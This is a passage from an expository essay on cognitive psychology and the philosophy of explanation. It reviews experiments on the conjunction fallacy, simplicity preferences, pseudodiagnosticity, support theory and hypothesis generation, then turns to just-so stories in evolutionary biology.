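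Tversky and Kahneman considered the likelihood reading and rejected it as a general explanation. In October 1980, 72 per cent of 93 people thought that if the tennis champion Björn Borg reached the 1981 Wimbledon final, he would more probably lose the first set and win the match than lose the first set. They argue that it makes no sense to suppose people were judging how probable it was that Borg would reach the final given the result of the match. But this objection doesn't rule out a looser version of the reading, because Borg had just won his fifth Wimbledon title, and that record supports the claim that he would win the match.

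The psychologist Katya Tentori and colleagues proposed a theory of this looser kind in 2013. They count evidence as supporting a claim if it makes the claim more probable. They predicted that the fallacy depends on how much the evidence supports the added detail, not on how probable the detail is. In one of their problems, Ollie has a degree in violin performance, and people judge whether he is an expert mountaineer. Adding that he gives music lessons, which his degree makes more probable, produced more fallacies than adding that he owns an umbrella, which is probable anyway because most people own one.

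Fisk, Marshall and colleagues (2023), in *An evaluation of the role of inductive confirmation*, found less support for the theory. They asked 80 students and staff at an English university to judge the probabilities in five such problems and then rate how strongly the evidence supported each claim. Higher ratings of support were associated with higher probabilities for the added detail on its own, but not with higher probabilities for the combination or with more fallacies. This counts against a simple link between support and error, though it does not directly contradict the umbrella result. Tentori and colleagues changed the detail and saw the number of errors change, whereas Fisk and colleagues looked for a link between errors and people's own ratings of support, which may be imprecise.

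People are less likely to judge a combination of two conditions more common than one of them alone when they are asked for numbers of people instead of percentages. Tversky and Kahneman asked 147 students what percentage of men had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one. The second figure was higher in 65 per cent of the students' answers. When the question was how many of 100 men fell into each group, 25 per cent of students made this error. That fell to 11 per cent among students who also had to estimate how many of the 100 were over 55. Counting people makes it easier to see that one group is part of the other, and makes people less likely to answer a question about support instead.

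### Simple and complex diagnoses

People often prefer explanations with fewer causes, even though extra detail can make a story more convincing. The extra detail about Linda fits her description, but a second cause explains nothing more when one cause already accounts for everything.

Lombrozo (2007), in *Simplicity and probability in causal explanation*, invented diseases for aliens on a planet called Zorg, so that students could not draw on medical knowledge. An alien has sore minttels and purple spots. Tritchet's syndrome always causes both symptoms, Morad's disease causes only the first, and a Humel infection causes only the second. Of the students who were not told how common the diseases were, 96 per cent said the syndrome was the most satisfying explanation. That is reasonable if the three diseases are about equally rare.

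In the next experiment, 144 students also learned how many of the 750 aliens had each disease. The syndrome always affected 50 aliens, while the numbers for the other two diseases varied between groups of students. One group was told that 250 aliens had Morad's disease and 220 had a Humel infection. If the two diseases are independent, about 73 aliens should have both, making the pair about one and a half times as common as the syndrome. In that group, 61 per cent of students still chose the syndrome. When the pair was twice as common as the syndrome, 67 per cent chose the syndrome, and when it was ten times as common, 39 per cent did.

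Lombrozo fitted a curve to the choices of all eight groups. Students responded to the frequencies by roughly the right amount, but as if they had started with odds of about 4 to 1 in favour of the single disease (95 per cent confidence interval 2.3 to 6). The two diseases had to be about four times as probable as the single disease before students were equally likely to choose them. The preference acted like an extra prior, although the frequencies already contained all the prior information.

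Students were asked for the most satisfying explanation, so choosing an improbable one was not necessarily a mistake. Lombrozo's last experiment tested whether they found the improbable explanation more satisfying or had trouble with the arithmetic, using the problem in which about 73 aliens have both diseases. When asked for the most probable explanation, 46 per cent chose the syndrome, which was not significantly below the earlier 61 per cent. When asked for the most satisfying explanation but told that about 73 aliens had both diseases, only 17 per cent chose the syndrome. Students seem to have relied on simplicity largely because they had not worked out how common the pair was, although most could do the sum when a separate question asked for it.

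A simple explanation can also distort what people remember of the evidence. In another experiment, 108 students watched screens of aliens, some of them visibly ill, and then estimated how common each disease was. The syndrome affected about 7 per cent of the aliens. When the pair of diseases was twice as common as the syndrome, students who had chosen the syndrome as the explanation estimated its frequency at 19 per cent on average, compared with 8 per cent among those who had chosen the pair. Lombrozo thinks it more likely that choosing the syndrome raised the estimates than that high estimates led students to choose it, because the two groups' estimates did not differ when the syndrome was a reasonable answer.

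In *Simplicity as a Cue to Probability*, Vrantsidis and Lombrozo (2022) examined which parts of Bayes' rule the preference for simple explanations affects. They had 233 people rate similar diagnoses without giving them any frequencies. On a scale from 0 to 100, people gave the single disease an average prior of 33 and a likelihood of 81, against 23 and 66 for the pair. They also rated it about 36 points higher as an explanation, and 27 of those points remained after a statistical adjustment for the priors and likelihoods. The 27 points may greatly overstate any bonus for good explanations of the kind van Fraassen criticised, because the adjustment adds priors and likelihoods, whereas Bayes' rule multiplies them. Multiplying the averages gives odds of about 1.8 to 1 for the single disease, or 64 per cent against 36 if these are the only two candidates, which is a gap of 28 points without any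 bonus. In a second experiment, people were given the priors and likelihoods and still preferred the simple explanation, though by less.

### When people prefer more causes

Johnson, Valenti and Keil (2019), in *Simplicity and Complexity Preferences in Causal Explanation*, argue that when people don't know the probabilities, they take simplicity as a sign of a high prior and complexity as a sign of a high likelihood. The balance between the two depends on the case. In their example, a patient is sneezing and has a stomach ache. The simpler explanation, a cold, is common but seldom causes both symptoms, while an allergy together with a stomach virus is rarer but would account for both.

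Their experiments support this. People favoured simple explanations more strongly when causes always produced their effects than when causes worked only some of the time. That makes sense, because if causes always work, both explanations have a likelihood of 1 and only their priors can differ. The preference was also stronger for physical systems than for social ones, where people expect events to have many causes.

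The rule about likelihoods is less certain than the one about priors. Vrantsidis and Lombrozo found that participants gave the simple explanation the higher likelihood, which is the reverse of the rule. In a further study they reproduced both results, and they attribute the difference to what each set of scenarios implied about whether the symptoms were independent. Researchers who used other materials, or who asked participants to rate the complexity of explanations themselves, have often found a preference for complex explanations, so a general preference for simplicity doesn't predict people's choices in every setting.

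### Causes that an explanation rules out

To say that one cause is responsible is often to say that others are absent, and people tend to overlook that part of the claim. Vrantsidis and Lombrozo, in *Inside Ockham’s Razor*, described a museum's collection of old clocks. Misplaced spring-plugs make a clock both run slow and skip hours, worn gears only make it run slow, and a winding malfunction only makes it skip hours. People compared two explanations for a clock with both problems:

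- misplaced spring-plugs, but not worn gears or a winding malfunction
- worn gears and a winding malfunction, but not misplaced spring-plugs

If each fault is independent and occurs in 20 per cent of clocks, 128 out of 1,000 clocks fit the first description and 32 fit the second. If each fault occurs in 80 per cent of clocks, 32 fit the first and 128 fit the second, because a fault is now rarely absent and the simple explanation requires two absences. Someone who ignored the absences would prefer the simple explanation in both cases, since one given fault is always more probable than two.

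The average ratings were much closer to that pattern. On a scale from −5 to 5, with positive numbers favouring the simple explanation, participants who diagnosed a clock with both problems gave average ratings of 1.84 when faults were rare and 1.13 when they were common. The second rating should have been as far below zero as the first was above it. Among the participants whose answers Vrantsidis and Lombrozo could classify, 43 per cent preferred the simple explanation in both cases, and only 14 per cent switched to the complex one when faults were common.

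Changing the story so that the absences mattered helped a little. In one version, someone used exactly 4 ounces of oil to refill either one machine that takes 4 ounces or two that take 2 ounces each, so a further refill would have pushed the total above 4 ounces. The share of people who changed their preference in the right direction rose from 16 to 34 per cent. Describing the absent cause as something present worked better. With machines in "high-power" or "low-power" mode instead of on or off, the average rating was 2.19 when high power was rare and −1.89 when it was common, almost a complete reversal.

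This makes Lombrozo's earlier results look worse. In the group for which the pair of diseases was ten times as common as the syndrome, most aliens had Morad's disease and most had a Humel infection. If the three diseases are independent, only about 2 of the 750 aliens would have the syndrome alone, while about 470 would have only the other two diseases. Students who meant that the alien had only the syndrome chose against odds of nearly 300 to 1.

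### Effects that nobody has checked

An explanation may also predict effects that no one has yet looked for. Khemlani, Gartenberg and colleagues report in *Uncertainty can increase explanatory credibility* that a 2011 study found that people who are uncertain prefer explanations that account only for what they have observed. Psychologists call this the *latent scope bias*, where "latent" refers to the unchecked effects.

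Suppose the restaurant owner has seen the lunch accounts, which are down, but not the dinner accounts. Roadworks would usually hurt lunch alone, and a new competitor would usually hurt both meals. If a fall at lunch is equally probable under both theories, the lunch accounts have a likelihood ratio of 1 and the odds stay at 2 to 1 for the competitor. An owner with the latent scope bias would lean towards the roadworks, because that theory predicts nothing beyond the fall already seen. The owner would be treating the unseen dinner accounts as if they showed no fall. This is reasonable only if hearing nothing about dinner is itself evidence, for example if the bookkeeper would certainly have mentioned a bad month at dinner.

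### Which formula fits people's rankings

The likelihood reading of the Linda problem suggests a more general test of whether people's rankings of explanations follow posterior probability or something closer to likelihood. *Evaluating computational models of explanation using human judgments* (Pacer, Williams and colleagues, 2013) compared four formulas that computer scientists had proposed for picking the best explanation.

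Participants learned how a set of causes worked and how common each one was. In one story, an alien's disease depended on a genetic risk factor and on whether the alien had been vaccinated. In another, either disease A caused a fever by itself, or disease B caused it together with disease C or D. The analysis covered 109 people. Of those who heard the first story, 73 per cent said the best explanation was the risk factor together with the lack of a vaccine. For the second story, 40 per cent named A and 43 per cent named B and C, although that pair was less probable and more complex than A alone.

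The table gives the correlation between each formula's ranking and how often people offered each explanation. A value of 1 would be perfect agreement.

| Formula | What puts an explanation high in the ranking | Gene and vaccine | Four diseases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most probable explanation | High posterior probability, with every unknown specified | 0.32 | −0.06 |
| Explanation tree | High posterior probability, with only some unknowns specified | 0.17 | 0.08 |
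| Most relevant explanation | High likelihood compared with the likelihoods of all the rivals added up | 0.83 | 0.20 |
| Causal explanation tree | Bringing about the cause would make the effect much more probable | 0.93 | 0.22 |

The two formulas that did best leave out how probable the explanation was to begin with. In a second experiment, 165 people rated explanations that the experimenters supplied, and the same two formulas again did best, though by small margins. So the first result was not just due to people having trouble thinking of the most probable explanation.

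The result is strong only for the simpler story. With four diseases, no formula came close to matching people's answers, and the best two correlations fell just short of statistical significance. One formula based on posterior probability was also at a disadvantage in the second experiment, because it gave a definite score to only 2 of the 13 explanations for the fever. People were also choosing the best explanation rather than the most probable one, so they may have known that B and C were less probable and still thought the pair explained more. This preference becomes dangerous when they go on to believe the explanation they ranked first.

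### Evidence in story order

In Nancy Pennington and Reid Hastie's *story model*, jurors arrange the evidence into a story about what happened and then choose the verdict that best fits that story. Lombrozo cites their experiments of 1988 and 1992, in which decisions depended on whether witnesses appeared in random order or in the order of a causal narrative.

When an experimenter chooses the order of the evidence, that order has nothing to do with whether the defendant is guilty, so it should not affect the verdict. It does anyway, and the forecasting experiment suggests this is because people find an event easier to believe when its cause comes just before it. Story order puts each cause next to its effect without adding any facts.

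A change in verdicts doesn't show which order led jurors closer to the truth. Testimony in random order is hard to follow, and jurors who hear it in sequence may notice real connections they would otherwise have missed. That would make verdicts more accurate if both sides presented their evidence equally well. But if only one side tells its evidence as a story, jurors are partly comparing the lawyers' skill. This is a problem for Allen and Stein's proposal that courts should choose the story that makes more sense.

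## Experiments on how people search for and weigh rival hypotheses

In the experiments on detail and simplicity, the experimenter usually supplied the explanations and people only had to compare them. The restaurant owner also has to think of the rival explanations and decide what to find out about each one. People in that position often attend to one hypothesis much more than to its rivals.

### Asking about one hypothesis

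A likelihood ratio compares how probable the same piece of evidence is under each of two hypotheses. In 1979, Michael Doherty, Clifford Mynatt, Ryan Tweney and Michael Schiavo reported that most people who can choose two probabilities to learn ask about two pieces of evidence under the same hypothesis, which doesn't give them a likelihood ratio. The psychologists called this *pseudodiagnosticity* because they thought such probabilities only appear to help people decide between the hypotheses.

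Doherty, Schiavo and colleagues (1981), in *The influence of feedback and diagnostic data on pseudodiagnosticity*, gave 167 students a version of the task. A diver has found a pot with a wide mouth and a curved handle. It comes from Coral Island or Shell Island, which have each shipped about 1,000 pots, so the prior odds are even. Each student could uncover two of these four figures before deciding where the pot came from:

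| Share of the island's pots with | Coral Island | Shell Island |
|---|---|---|
| A wide mouth | 61% | 66% |
| A curved handle | 52% | 58% |

A student who asks only about Coral Island learns that most of its pots have wide mouths and most have curved handles, and will probably conclude that the pot came from there. But both features are more common on Shell Island, and if they are independent, together they favour Shell Island by about 1.2 to 1.

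The student can't tell from the 61 per cent alone which island the pot more likely came from, because that also depends on the share of Shell Island's pots with wide mouths, which the student hasn't seen. If that share were 5 per cent, the probability that the pot came from Coral Island would be 92 per cent. If it were also 61 per cent, the probability would stay at 50 per cent, and if all Shell Island's pots had wide mouths, the probability would fall to 38 per cent.

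On the first of four such problems, only 20 per cent of the control group asked about the same feature on both islands, compared with 33 per cent on the fourth. The students learned after each problem whether they had named the right island, but this feedback often reinforced bad choices. All 41 control students who chose badly on the third problem but still named the right island chose badly again on the fourth.

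Another group had to uncover a third figure after each answer, and this figure always completed a pair for one feature. By the fourth problem, 71 per cent of this group were choosing a matching pair. Students were most likely to change their method if they had been wrong and had seen a complete pair. Only 38 per cent of all the students who ended up choosing well could explain why both islands' figures mattered.

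Medical training doesn't seem to prevent the habit. *On people's understanding of the diagnostic implications of probabilistic data* (Doherty, Chadwick and colleagues, 1996) describes an experiment with 65 medical students who had finished their academic courses. The students read about a patient with a fever and a rash who had one of two equally common diseases. They were told that 84 per cent of people with disease A get the rash, and could then ask for one more figure. Only 11 students asked for the matching figure about the rival disease in both of the problems they received.

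People are much better at choosing useful evidence when they can see how common each feature is under both hypotheses. In a 1986 experiment by Richard Skov and Steven Sherman, people had to find out whether an invisible creature was a Glom or a Fizo. They saw, for example, that 10 per cent of Gloms and 50 per cent of Fizos wear hula hoops, while 28 per cent of Gloms and 32 per cent of Fizos eat iron ore. Most asked about features that differed sharply between the two, such as hula hoops. People tend to skip this comparison when they have to gather the figures themselves.

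### Whether asking about one hypothesis is a mistake

Crupi, Tentori and Lombardi (2009), in *Pseudodiagnosticity Revisited*, argue that the supposedly worthless choice is often the best one. Their argument depends on people in these tasks already knowing that the patient has both symptoms, or that the pot has both features. Crupi and colleagues treat each unseen figure as equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100 per cent, with an average of 50 per cent.

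Suppose two diseases are equally common and 65 per cent of people with disease A have the first symptom. The unknown figure for disease B averages 50 per cent, so disease A already has a probability of 0.65/(0.65 + 0.50), or 57 per cent. Asking how common the first symptom is in disease B would raise the expected chance of a correct diagnosis to about 62 per cent. Asking how common the second symptom is in disease A would raise it to about 65 per cent. The second question is better because the answer may be very low, which would be stronger evidence against disease A than any high figure for the first symptom in disease B.

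By the same analysis, if only 35 per cent of people with disease A have the first symptom, disease B becomes the more probable diagnosis, and it is better to ask about B. In experiments by Mynatt, Doherty and Dragan (1993), when the first figure was 65 per cent, 59 per cent of people asked for the second figure about the same hypothesis, but when it was 35 per cent, 57 per cent asked about the rival. Crupi and colleagues conclude that these tasks can't distinguish a bias from good reasoning, though they don't claim that people carry out the calculation.

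Under the same assumptions, the students who asked about Coral Island twice made a defensible choice. Before seeing any figures, a student has a 68 per cent chance of naming the right island with two figures about one island, and a 67 per cent chance with a matching pair. After seeing 61 and 52 per cent, a student who assumes 50 per cent for both missing figures should consider Coral Island 56 per cent probable, so that conclusion was reasonable even though it was wrong.

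The weak point is the assumption that the figures for the two hypotheses are unrelated. Neighbouring islands may well make similar pots, and a symptom that is common in one disease is often common in others. If lunch trade is generally more fragile than dinner trade, many causes will produce a lunch-only loss. An owner who learns that new competitors often cause such a loss should then expect roadworks to do so too, but can find out which does so more often only by asking about both. The experiments on pseudodiagnosticity therefore show which figures people ask for, but whether the habit misleads them depends on how the figures are related in each case.

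Tsiourpas, Vallee-Tourangeau and Kordoutis (2010), in *Determinants of diagnostic and pseudodiagnostic information selection*, found that people were more likely to choose a matching pair when they had to decide what to do than when they only had to draw a conclusion.

### Plausible and implausible causes

A person who finds a cause implausible has less reason to concentrate on it. Goedert, Ellefson and Rehder, in *Differences in the Weighting and Choice of Evidence for Plausible versus Implausible Causes*, tested whether such people pay more attention to what happens without the cause. Evidence about a possible cause falls into four cells:

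| | Effect occurs | Effect does not occur |
|---|---|---|
| Cause present | A | B |
| Cause absent | C | D |

Cells A and B show how often the effect follows the cause, and cells C and D show how often it happens without the cause. People usually rely most on cell A and least on cell D. One explanation is that they use a *positive test strategy*, looking mainly at cases where something should happen if their hypothesis is true.

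In the first experiment, students played a police officer investigating car accidents and a doctor investigating skin rashes. For the accidents, half the students considered a plausible cause, severed brake lines, and half an implausible one, leather seats. They saw figures from 16 garages and 16 doctors' offices, and used each place's figures alone to judge how strongly the cause produced the effect, on a scale from −100 to 100. The correlation between a student's judgements and the numbers in one cell of the two-by-two table (cause present or absent, effect present or absent) measured how much weight the student gave that cell. The second experiment added two more effects, stress and healthy plants, and stated the numbers in all four cells outright.

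In the third and fourth experiments, students chose which cases to see. They could ask for a car with severed brake lines or one without, for example, and then learned whether it had been in an accident. At the end of every experiment except the first, students also listed all the causes of each effect they could think of. Goedert and colleagues made four predictions about students with an implausible cause:

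| Prediction | Result |
|---|---|
| Less weight on cells A and B | Confirmed in all three experiments that measured weights |
| More weight on cells C and D | Failed: the weight was similar in experiments 1 and 4, and lower in experiment 2 |
| More requests for cases without the cause | Small difference in experiment 3; similar in experiment 4, but not statistically significant |
| Larger shifts among students who can think of more causes | Inconsistent, and partly reversed in experiment 4 |

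These results come from American students, 113 in the first experiment and between 101 and 124 in each of the last three. The first experiment also had a smaller British group, whose weights followed a different pattern.

The failure of the second prediction matters most for the original idea, because doubting one explanation was apparently not enough to make students look for another. Students who doubted that leather seats cause accidents took less notice of accidents in cars with leather seats, but they did not look for signs of another cause in the other cars. They also did not list more causes than students who had a plausible one.

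The results don't match simpler accounts either. If people just trusted all the data less when a cause seemed implausible, the weights of all four cells would have fallen by similar amounts, which roughly happened in the second experiment but not in the first or fourth. Under Bayes' rule, a low prior can keep the final probability low, but it doesn't justify counting some cells and discounting others.

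The students' choices of cases also qualify the claim that people ignore what happens without the cause. When the screen offered cases with the cause and cases without it side by side, students chose almost evenly. In the third experiment, they asked for cases with the cause 52 per cent of the time when it was implausible and 54 per cent when it was plausible. In the fourth, the figures were 54 and 57 per cent.

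### Causes missing from the list

In the tasks so far, people knew what the alternatives were, but they are much worse at allowing for alternatives that nobody has named. Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein (1978) showed this with a fault tree, a diagram in which engineers divide the possible causes of a failure into branches. Their tree for why a car might not start had six named branches (the battery, the starting system, the fuel system, the ignition, other engine trouble and vandalism) and a seventh for all other problems.

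People who saw the full tree attributed 7.8 per cent of failures to "all other problems" and 39 per cent to the starting system, the ignition and vandalism. Another group saw a tree without those branches, so the share they gave to "all other problems" should have risen to about 47 per cent, but it rose only to 14 per cent. They shared most of the missing failures among the branches they could still see. Experienced mechanics also failed to allow for everything that was missing.

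People may reasonably assume that an expert's list of causes includes the important ones, which would partly excuse the error. The full tree may also have made people overestimate the named branches, in which case 47 per cent is too high a standard. But the two groups gave very different answers to the same question about the same cars, so at least one group was far from correct.

Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler explained such results in *Support Theory* (1994). They proposed that people assign probabilities to descriptions of events, not to the events themselves. A description brings to mind a certain amount of support, written s, and the judged probability of hypothesis A as opposed to B is:

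P(A rather than B) = s(A) / [s(A) + s(B)]

Replacing a general description of an event with a list of specific possibilities, which Tversky and Koehler call *unpacking*, usually increases the support people assign to the event. "An accident" and "a traffic accident, a drowning, an electrocution or any other accident" describe the same event, but the longer description reminds people of more ways an accident can happen.

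Suppose the owner gives the competitor theory 4 units of support and "something else" also 4, and so thinks the competitor theory is 50 per cent probable. A friend then splits "something else" into roadworks (3 units), staff working from home (2), bad reviews (1) and any other cause (2). The alternatives now total 8 units, so the probability the owner gives the competitor theory falls to 33 per cent, although the owner has learned nothing new about the restaurant.

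In one of Tversky and Koehler's experiments, students estimated that 58 per cent of deaths were from natural causes. Other students judged heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, and their average estimates added up to 73 per cent. Their theory predicts that the probabilities people give to two complementary descriptions will add up to 100 per cent, but that splitting either description further will raise the total. The effect is stronger when people judge probabilities than when they judge frequencies, much as counting people reduced the conjunction fallacy.

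Support theory may explain why people give too little weight to the catch-all hypothesis. No one has described the possibilities in it, so people see little support for it. Listing those possibilities separately, or "unpacking" them, can correct this, but support theory doesn't specify how many to list. Someone who wants to make a theory look improbable can keep naming rivals, and each one may add support to the catch-all, whether or not it deserves any.

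In *Neglect of Alternative Causes in Predictive but Not Diagnostic Reasoning*, Fernbach, Darlow and Sloman (2010) found that medical professionals and undergraduates neglected other causes when judging how probable an effect was given a cause, but not when judging how probable a cause was given its effect. The first judgement is a likelihood. For example, the probability that takings fall if a competitor has opened should include the chance that they fall for some other reason, so an owner who thinks only of the competitor will underestimate it.

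### Generating a hypothesis and being given one

If people give too little weight to alternatives that nobody has named, they should be less confident in a hypothesis when they have just been thinking about alternatives. *Confidence Judgments by Actors and Observers* (Koehler and Harvey, 1997) describes experiments that Koehler published in 1994. Some people proposed a hypothesis, such as which film would win the Oscar for best picture, and judged its probability. Others judged a hypothesis that someone else had proposed. Both groups judged the same set of hypotheses, but the people who had proposed them were less confident.

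The difference reversed when everyone saw a complete list of options. People who picked an option from the list were then more confident in it than people who judged someone else's pick. Koehler's explanation is that someone who thinks of an answer usually considers several others first and still has them in mind, whereas someone who is given the answer thinks only about whether it is right or wrong. A list gives everyone the same alternatives. The remaining difference is that people pick the option their own knowledge favours, while the knowledge of the person judging that pick may favour another.

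Koehler and Harvey repeated the comparison with 60 countries, which people had to identify from an outline and facts such as population and literacy rate. The 14 people who guessed the countries were 38 per cent confident on average, and 32 per cent of their guesses were right. Another 14 people, who judged the same guesses, were 50 per cent confident on average. The judges were therefore much more overconfident, and also worse at telling right guesses from wrong ones.

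Two other results fit the explanation less well. A third group had to write down another possible country before judging each guess, which should have made them more cautious, but they were 52 per cent confident. In Koehler's earlier experiments, people became more confident in their own answers after an unrelated task, presumably because they had forgotten the alternatives. But in the country experiment, people who made all 60 guesses before judging any were no more confident than those who judged each guess immediately. Koehler and Harvey suggest that guessing so many countries may have kept the alternatives in people's minds.

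The advantage of having produced the answer also depends on the task, and was much smaller when the answers were dates of historical events. In a third experiment, in which people tried to bring an outcome into a desired range, those who made the decisions were more confident than those who watched. So the finding applies to people who have had to search through several possibilities, and doesn't show that inventors of theories are generally modest. An owner who thinks of a competitor and stops there hasn't done such a search, and neither had the students in the firefighter experiments, since the experimenters gave them a link to explain.

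### How hypotheses come to mind

Several models explain these findings by describing how people come up with hypotheses in the first place. In HyGene, which Rick Thomas, Michael Dougherty and colleagues published in 2008, the evidence acts as a cue to memory:

1. The evidence brings back similar cases from the past.
2. Those cases suggest hypotheses, and the best-matching ones enter a small set that the person can keep in mind at once.
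3. The person stops searching after several attempts that produce nothing better.
4. The person judges each hypothesis by its strength compared with the others in the set, and the set also guides what to look for next.

If only one hypothesis enters the set, it has no competition, and the person looks for more information about it. The model therefore links overconfidence to pseudodiagnosticity. It also explains why distraction can matter, because other demands on the mind leave less room for rival hypotheses.

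Ishita Dasgupta, Eric Schulz and Samuel Gershman (2017) proposed in *Where do hypotheses come from?* that people sample hypotheses one after another, and modeled this with a statistical method called Markov chain Monte Carlo. In the model, a person starts with one hypothesis and thinks of another close to it. If the new one is more probable, given its prior and the evidence, the person moves to it. If it is less probable, the person sometimes moves anyway, with a probability equal to the new hypothesis's probability divided by the old one's. The probability the person assigns to a hypothesis is the share of time they spend on it.

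Suppose the restaurant owner starts by blaming the competitor, but roadworks are three times as probable. The owner always switches to roadworks when they come to mind, but switches back only one time in three when the competitor comes to mind. After many steps, the owner will have spent 75 per cent of the time on roadworks, which matches their probability. Like the odds form of Bayes' rule, the method compares only two theories at a time. But an owner who stops after one or two steps will have spent far too much time on the starting hypothesis.

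This explains why it matters who supplies the hypothesis. People who are given one start their search from it and may not get far, while people who produce their own have already considered others. Unlike support theory, the model also predicts that unpacking a hypothesis can lower its judged probability if the examples are poor. Dasgupta and colleagues asked people how probable it was that a scene containing, say, a table also contained an object whose name begins with C. Mentioning typical examples such as a chair raised the estimates, and mentioning improbable ones such as a canoe lowered them. On this account, the improbable examples lead people to start searching among other improbable objects. The model also predicts that time pressure and mental load will strengthen these effects, but the experiments only partly confirmed this.

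In both models, neglecting rivals is a sensible use of limited effort. Each further hypothesis takes time to find and test, and if people recall the most probable ones first, the later ones rarely change the decision. Suppose four causes have probabilities of 50, 25, 15 and 10 per cent. Someone who thinks of only the first two will still pick the most probable cause, but will give it a probability of 67 per cent, and someone who thinks of only the first will be certain of it. The shortcut doesn't change the choice here, but it makes the person overconfident, and so less willing to make a check that might be worthwhile.

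Sieck, Merkle and Van Zandt make a similar argument in *Option fixation* (2007) about general-knowledge questions with two possible answers, such as whether Shakespeare was born in Stratford or London. They propose that people pick the more familiar answer, search memory for facts that would explain why it is right, and base their confidence on how good the explanation is. This takes less effort than examining both answers and rarely leads to a different choice. In two experiments, people who judged each answer as if it were the only one offered were less overconfident. This reduction is better evidence that people fixate on one answer than overconfidence alone, which can also result from random errors in their estimates.

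The defence from limited effort works only if the first hypotheses to come to mind are good ones. People more easily remember causes that are recent or vivid, as well as those that are common. An owner whose cousin lost a café to a new competitor will think of competitors first, even if they are rare in this street. When someone else chooses the starting point, as a lawyer or a salesman does, it may be far from the most probable hypothesis.

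### Explanations in place of evidence

For *The Skills of Argument* (1991), the psychologist Deanna Kuhn asked 160 people, from teenagers to people in their sixties, why prisoners return to crime, why children fail at school and what causes unemployment. She also asked how they knew and what evidence they would use to convince someone else.

Fewer than half the answers contained what Kuhn called genuine evidence, which is distinct from the theory and bears on whether it is true. Many people instead gave what she called pseudoevidence, a description of how the cause could lead to the result. Someone who blamed school failure on trouble at home might describe a child who lies awake while the parents argue and can't concentrate the next day. Kuhn concluded that many people do not clearly distinguish a theory from the evidence for it.

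Sarah Brem and Lance Rips (2000) interpreted Kuhn's findings differently in *Explanation and Evidence in Informal Argument*. Kuhn's interviewees had no statistics about prisoners or schools, so they may have offered explanations because they had nothing else. When Brem and Rips asked people to imagine they could get any evidence they wanted, more of them described genuine evidence. Brem and Rips concluded that many people know the difference between explanation and evidence but rely on explanations when evidence is scarce.

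Their result counts against the strongest version of Kuhn's claim, because people who couldn't distinguish evidence from explanation would not have improved when they were free to imagine evidence. But some people still offered explanations, so the result doesn't show that everyone can make the distinction. It also doesn't show that people who can make it will remember to do so when nobody asks them what evidence would be best.

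Offering an explanation without evidence is reasonable if the speaker treats it as a suggestion. The story of the child who lies awake, like any how-possibly explanation, shows only that trouble at home could cause failure at school. A shortage of evidence is no reason to believe that it usually does.

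## After-the-fact explanations in evolutionary biology and published research

The people Kuhn interviewed were not experts on prisons or schools. Scientists can make the same mistake in their own subject, by treating an explanation of how something could have happened as evidence that it did. Evolutionary biologists have argued about this since the 1970s, and psychologists have found a version of it in their own journals.

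### From Kipling to the spandrels

Rudyard Kipling's *Just So Stories* (1902) tell children how the leopard got its spots and the elephant its trunk. They began as bedtime stories that his daughter Josephine wanted told just so, without a word changed. In 1921, Sigmund Freud reported that a critic had used "just-so story" to criticize his theory that religion and morality began when a band of brothers killed their father. Freud answered that such a hypothesis deserved credit if it brought coherence to more and more subjects, but he didn't say what would count against it.

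The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould made the phrase "just-so story" common in biology. Many writers trace it to a paper he wrote with the geneticist Richard Lewontin, but Olson and Arroyo-Santos (2015), in *How to Study Adaptation (and Why to Do It That Way)*, point out that Gould and Lewontin's paper mentions neither Kipling nor just-so stories. Gould used the phrase in other essays.

*The Spandrels of San Marco and the Panglossian Paradigm* (Gould and Lewontin, 1979) makes the argument that people now associate with the phrase "just-so story". It criticises biologists who divide an animal into separate traits and explain each one as shaped by natural selection for a purpose. Spandrels are the tapering spaces between the arches that hold up the dome of St Mark's in Venice. Any dome on rounded arches leaves such spaces. Artists filled these with mosaics that fit so well that a visitor might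 think the architect had planned the arches around them. A trait can likewise be a by-product of how an animal grows, even if the animal now uses it.

Gould and Lewontin argue that when one adaptive story fails, biologists replace it with another and don't suspect that they need a different kind of explanation. They also argue that biologists often accept a story merely because it is consistent with natural selection, although "plausible stories can always be told". They agree that selection is the most important cause of evolution, and they allow that some of the stories they criticise may be true. They object to a procedure that could never lead anyone to reject an adaptive explanation.

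Their main example is a 1976 study of mountain bluebirds by David Barash. While the male of a pair was away looking for food, Barash put a stuffed male near the nest. He did this three times at each of two nests, ten days apart, once before the female laid eggs and twice afterwards. The first time, the returning males attacked the dummy and, less often, their own mates. By the third time, they attacked the dummy much less and their mates hardly at all. Barash reasoned that a rival is a threat only before the female lays eggs, when the rival could still father the chicks, and concluded that the results were consistent with evolutionary theory.

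But the males may have learned that the dummy was harmless. That would also make them calmer each time, so the decline has a likelihood ratio close to 1 and hardly favours either explanation. Gould and Lewontin suggest showing the dummy to a male for the first time after the eggs are laid. He should ignore it if Barash is right and attack it if the earlier males had only got used to it.

In 1978 another team repeated the study with eastern bluebirds, and no male attacked his mate at any stage. The team suggested that spare females were scarce in this species, so a male who drove his mate away would struggle to replace her, and added that both studies were consistent with evolutionary theory. Someone could test this auxiliary assumption by counting unmated birds. Until then, the theory fits both attacks and their absence, so neither result supports it.

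Other stories can be disproved by checking a single fact. The philosopher Herbert Spencer once told the scientist Francis Galton that the ridges on our fingertips must exist to protect the delicate openings of the sweat glands, which he thought lay between the ridges. Galton replied that Spencer's arguments were "beautiful and deserved to be true", but that the glands open along the tops of the ridges.

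Case histories like these show that intelligent experts can accept an explanation because it fits. They can't show how often this happens, because Gould and Lewontin chose examples that supported their argument and did not count the careful studies. They also can't show why it happens. Barash may have failed to think of the simpler explanation, or thought of it and found it unconvincing, or lacked the time for another season's fieldwork.

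### Testing an adaptive story

Every historical science has to start from conjecture, since nobody can watch the past. In *The Spaniels of St. Marx and the Panglossian Paradox*, Queller (1995) replies to Gould and Lewontin that what they call stories are hypotheses, which take time to test. Queller concedes that biologists in the 1970s rushed to propose adaptive explanations, sometimes with little regard for evidence, but compares them to prospectors who stake their claims first and test the gold later.

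The biologist Ernst Mayr also defends the search for adaptations in *How to Carry Out the Adaptationist Program?* (1983). He points out that trying another hypothesis when the first one fails is normal in every science. Researchers studying how birds navigate, for example, investigated the sun, the stars, magnetism and smell in turn. Asking what a structure is for has also been productive, as when William Harvey's question about the valves in veins helped him discover the circulation of the blood. Mayr even argues that biologists should settle for chance only after every attempt at an adaptive explanation has failed, because nobody can prove that a trait arose by chance.

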